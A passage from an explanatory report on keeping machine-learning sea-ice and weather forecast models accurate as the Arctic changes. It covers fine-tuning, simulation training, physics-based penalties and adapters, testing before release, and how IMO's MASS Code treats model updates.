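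For forecasts of a few days, forecasters can correct errors without using data from past years by subtracting only the error in the starting map, as Palerme and colleagues did. With this correction, ECMWF's forecasts for November 2023 to January 2024 were more accurate than persistence in most regions. The correction doesn't remove errors that develop later in the forecast.

### Fine-tuning on recent data

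Developers can fine-tune a trained model by continuing its training on recent data. This takes less data than training a new model, because the fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned from the longer record, though how much depends on how long they continue training.

In the earlier drift example, the model learned that ice moves at 1 per cent of wind speed, but the ice now moves at 2 per cent. Suppose each pass through the recent data closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After k passes, the model's ratio is

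2 − 0.9ᵏ per cent

which is about 1.5 per cent after seven passes and 1.9 per cent after 22. The number of passes therefore has much the same effect as the length of the training record. With few passes, the model stays close to the old ice. With many, it fits the new ice but predicts almost twice the real drift for a thick floe.

When Rackow and colleagues tested two fine-tuned weather models in the warmer climate of a simulated 2049, both models' forecasts still cooled over land. ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS on its own operational analyses for 2019 and 2020, and Google DeepMind had fine-tuned GraphCast on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021.

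Fine-tuning may still be useful. The fine-tuning data came from a climate well over 1 K colder than the simulated 2049, so they contained few examples of such warmth. The models also differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require comparing the same model with and without it. The results do show that a few recent years of data are not enough to remove the drift in a much warmer climate.

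### Training on simulated climates

Simulations can supply training data for conditions that have not yet occurred. Reweighting fails when the record contains no thin ice, but a climate model can simulate as much of it as developers want. The learned model's accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulation is. Koo and Rahnemoonfar warn that simulated data have a different distribution from real data and that large simulations can be expensive to produce.

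An imperfect simulation can still help. Suppose real thin ice drifts at 2 per cent of wind speed and simulated thin ice at 2.5 per cent. In a wind of 15 metres per second, a model trained on the simulation would overestimate a day's drift by about 6.5 km, while the model trained only on thick ice would underestimate it by 13 km. Developers can later fine-tune the simulation-trained model on observations, but if those include no thin ice, developers can't use them to find out that 2.5 per cent is too high.

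The measured benefits are small so far. Training IceNet on simulations first barely improved it. Training on data from a warmer climate doesn't guarantee an unbiased model either, as ACE2's cold bias showed. FloeNet, a newer sea ice model, keeps explicit budgets of ice mass and area, and the title of its 2026 paper says it "generalizes across climates".

Developers can also train a model on simulations from one climate model and test it on simulations from another. If it does well on both, it has probably not just learned the errors of one climate model, although the two climate models may share some errors.

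### Adding physical rules to the training

Physical laws stay the same as the ice thins, so developers can try to build them into a network. Koo and Rahnemoonfar did this for a network that predicts the next day's ice velocity and concentration. It consists of two linked U-Nets, one for each quantity, which exchange information at six points. The physical rules start from the equation for the area of ice:

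∂A/∂t + ∇·(uA) = S

Here A is the concentration as a fraction, u is the ice velocity, ∇·(uA) is the net outflow of ice from a place, and S is the change due to freezing and melting. Ordinary training minimises only the squared difference from observations, L_data. Koo and Rahnemoonfar added two penalties:

L = L_data + λ₁ L_motion + λ₂ L_growth

L_motion = u² + v² where the predicted concentration is below 15 per cent, and 0 elsewhere

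L_growth = max(0, |∂A/∂t + ∇·(uA)| − 1)

L_motion, in which u and v are the two components of velocity, penalises the network for predicting moving ice where there is hardly any ice. L_growth penalises a prediction that implies more than 100 percentage points of freezing or melting in one day, which is a change in concentration of more than 1. Suppose enough ice to cover half of a square flows out of it in a day, but the network predicts that the concentration there rises by 0.6. Freezing would have to add 1.1, so the penalty is 0.1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the penalties count. A last step in the network keeps every concentration between 0 and 100 per cent.

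The researchers trained the network with and without these rules on data from 2009 to 2015, using either all the days or a random sample of them. The table gives root-mean-square errors for 2016 to 2022, with both weights set to 0.2.

| Training days | Velocity error without rules (km/day) | With rules | Concentration error without rules (points) | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,177 | 2.68 | 2.63 | 6.20 | 5.85 |
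| 1,088 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 6.61 | 6.22 |
| 436 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

The rules helped slightly in every case, reducing the velocity error by 1 to 3 per cent and the concentration error by 6 to 10 per cent, with the largest gains for the smallest sample. When Koo and Rahnemoonfar cut the training data to a fifth, the concentration error rose by 14 per cent for the network with rules and 19 per cent for the ordinary network, although they conclude that the network with rules performs consistently whatever the number of training days. An ordinary network trained on all the days did better than one with rules trained on a fifth of them.

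Changing the weights of the penalties had no consistent effect on the concentration error, so much of that gain may come from the limit on the output rather than from the penalties.

The ice was sparser and faster in the later years, so the test includes a real shift, but it doesn't show that the rules helped because of that shift. Showing this would require comparing the gain in the later years with the gain on unused days from 2009 to 2015. If the gains were equal, the rules would just make the network more accurate in both periods. A small random sample isn't a substitute for unfamiliar ice either, because it comes from the same seven years as the full set.

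Neither penalty includes ice thickness or the balance of forces between wind, water and ice, which matter most for drift. A network could predict that ice drifts at 1 per cent of wind speed when it actually drifts at 2 per cent, and neither penalty would apply. The study also leaves out data within 50 km of the coast, and therefore any strait less than 100 km wide, which is a gap in the evidence for ships.

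### A physical core with adapters

Another approach makes physics part of the forecast itself. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Neural Modeling of Daily Arctic Sea-Ice Concentration Evolution*, first move the ice across a grid using a given ice velocity. A small network then estimates freezing and melting from the temperatures of the air and sea and the flow of heat. A larger network corrects what remains:

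forecast = physical estimate + learned correction

with the result limited to between 0 and 100 per cent.

A program that moves ice across a grid can lose some of it. Interpolation loses a little at each step, and when floes converge, capping concentration at 100 per cent discards the excess. The team's program restores the lost area and stores the excess until there is room for it. When it did not restore the lost area, the 14-day error of the transport step was 25 per cent larger.

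The team trained this core on reanalysis data from 2015 to 2021 and tested it on 2022 to 2024. Over 14 days, the average absolute error was 3.9 percentage points for persistence, 3.7 for the physical steps alone, and 2.0 with the learned correction. The best of seven other networks, based on IceNet's design, had an error of 2.4. In runs that started on 1 January and received no further ice maps, the error averaged 2.4 points over the year.

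These were simulations, not forecasts, because the core received reanalysis values of ice velocity, temperature and heat for every future day, which a ship wouldn't have in advance. To make real forecasts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reanalysis values with forecasts from TOPAZ5 and GFS, the US weather service's global model, and started from a satellite map. The core then predicted far too little ice, with an average error almost four times that of persistence.

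To correct this, the team kept the core's parameters fixed and trained small adapters around it. For temperature and heat, an adapter rescales the forecast, shifts it and adds a local correction. For velocity, it also rotates the direction. If TOPAZ5 moved the ice 10 per cent too fast and 5 degrees too far to the right, the adapter could multiply the speed by about 0.9 and rotate the direction 5 degrees to the left. Further adapters correct the core's output. The team trained the adapters on 366 forecasts from September 2023 to August 2024 and tested them on 336 forecasts from the following year.

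| Ten-day forecasts | Average absolute error (points) | Integrated ice edge error (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.36 | 0.51 |
| Core without adapters | 12.60 | 1.25 |
| Core with basic input adapters | 3.84 | 0.48 |
| Core with all adapters | 3.24 | 0.43 |

The adapters removed most of the damage, but the final model's average error was only 4 per cent lower than that of a persistence forecast. Its ice edge error was 16 per cent lower. Persistence had the lower average error for the first three days. By day 10, the model's average error was 12 per cent lower and its ice edge error was 26 per cent lower. The model would therefore be more useful to a crew planning several days ahead than to one choosing a course for tomorrow.

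The shift in this experiment came mainly from a change in data source rather than climate. The core had done well on 2022 to 2024 with reanalysis inputs, so later years alone can't explain the sudden loss of accuracy. All the years used also fall within the plateau in September sea ice extent. The experiment therefore shows how adapters can help a model recover from a new sensor or weather model, which can do as much harm as a change in the ice. It doesn't show whether the core would still work in a much warmer Arctic. Zhang and colleagues leave independent tests on other years and forecast products to future work.

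The core takes ice velocity as an input instead of working it out from the wind. This could help as the ice thins, because faster drift doesn't make the core's transport step outdated, but TOPAZ5 still has to forecast that drift correctly. Keeping the core's weights fixed also preserves any errors it learned about freezing and melting. The team's comparison of adapters kept the core fixed in every network, so it doesn't show whether retraining the whole network would have worked better.

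The adapters are also limited by a short training record of one year of forecasts. When a supplier upgrades its weather or ocean forecast model, developers may need to train new adapters on another year of data. They can get that data sooner if the supplier runs the new system on past dates, but ECMWF's experience with AIFS shows that five months of trial data may be too little.

### Releasing an updated model

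Before releasing an updated model, developers should test it on seasons left out of its training data. The latest one or two seasons show how well it works in current ice. Older extreme years, such as 1996 (high ice extent) and 2012 (low ice extent), show whether it still works in rare conditions.

Developers should compare a model's errors in ordinary and severe seasons separately. Suppose an update reduces the error in ordinary seasons from 20 km to 18 km but raises it in severe seasons from 40 km to 70 km. If one season in 20 is severe, the average error falls from 21 km to 20.6 km. Developers who compare only averages would release the update, even though it makes the model much worse in severe seasons, when ships most need it.

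When developers keep recent seasons out of training to test a model, that model doesn't learn from the newest ice. They can test the training procedure with several cut-off years and then apply it to all the data, but the resulting model hasn't been tested on seasons it didn't train on. Running it alongside the old model during the next season provides that test. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers choose every release by its score on 1996 and 2012, they gradually fit the model to those two years.

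A model can also score well because it has received information from the future. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by changing the inputs for days 8 to 14 and confirming that the forecasts for the first seven days stayed the same. A network of the same size had a lower 14-day error, 1.9 points instead of 2.4, because it could use inputs from days after the one it was forecasting. In a test on past data, those inputs come from a reanalysis that reflects what later happened.

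While the two models run side by side, the crew should keep using the old one and developers should compare both with the ice that forms. Suppose the daily difference between the models' errors has a standard deviation of 6 km, and errors persist for about five days. A 120-day season then gives only about 24 independent comparisons, enough to detect an average difference of about 2.4 km or more with 95 per cent confidence. One season is enough to detect a serious fault but not to confirm a small improvement. Developers still need the old extreme years because a fault may not occur under that season's conditions.

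Developers can return to an old model only if they still have the kinds of input it was trained on. A supplier may have stopped producing them, as happened with the satellite products that NSIDC discontinued in 2025, so developers should check before each release that the old version still runs on current data. They should also store its settings, including the alarm thresholds and the safety margins in the route program. A new model with old thresholds could raise false alarms or miss real hazards.

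Model size also matters for software that runs on the ship. The learned correction in Zhang and colleagues' core has about 0.56 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, sending it over a link of 2,400 bits a second would take about two hours. Sending one of MET-AICE's ten networks, which has 39 million parameters, would take six days. A crew with a poor link should therefore load the new version in port and keep the old one on board.

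### When an update needs new approval

If the MASS Code applies to the ship, a model update may also require a new assessment. The ship's concept of operations is a document that describes the ship and how people and systems share its tasks. IMO asks for it to be re-evaluated whenever the ship's hardware, software, operation or management changes. If a change to the systems or original assumptions alters the document, the affected part of the risk assessment should be repeated, and the flag state may decide how much work that requires.

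The ship should also have an additional survey after a major modification. IMO's examples include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system, but accuracy isn't listed. A retrained model can be compatible, secure and stable but still place the ice edge 50 km too far north. It would need a survey if the flag state regarded the retraining as a major modification.

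A ship can begin operating while its systems are still being tested if the flag state issues a provisional certificate for a set period and area. IMO expects extra protection during such tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For a new ice model, officers could choose the route themselves while the software planned its own for comparison. But this provision is part of the process for approving a ship, and IMO doesn't explain whether a ship with a full certificate could use it for an update.

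The Code's chapters on approval, risk assessment and software don't cover retraining. If developers retrained a model every month and each re-evaluation took six weeks, every version would be out of date before it was approved. An operator might then keep an old model to avoid the paperwork, even if the new one was safer.

IMO wants software tested throughout its life to check that it remains effective. This should apply even to a model that stays the same while the ice changes. The software chapter sets no interval for these tests and doesn't require them to use recent ice conditions.

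Updates on shore are harder still to classify. When ECMWF replaced AIFS in May 2026, ships whose route programs used its forecasts received different inputs even though their own software hadn't changed. IMO tells companies to consider the complexity of data services in their safety management, but the chapters on surveys and approval don't cover whether a supplier's new model counts as a change to the ship. Operators could require suppliers to announce upgrades in advance and provide trial forecasts from the new version.

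A flag state could approve a retraining procedure instead of each new model. The procedure would specify the test years, the largest acceptable errors in ordinary and severe ice, and the conditions for returning to the old version. A new model could go into use after a short review if it stayed within those limits, but would otherwise need a full assessment. The Code allows this because the flag state decides how much of a risk assessment to repeat, though two flag states could treat the same update differently.
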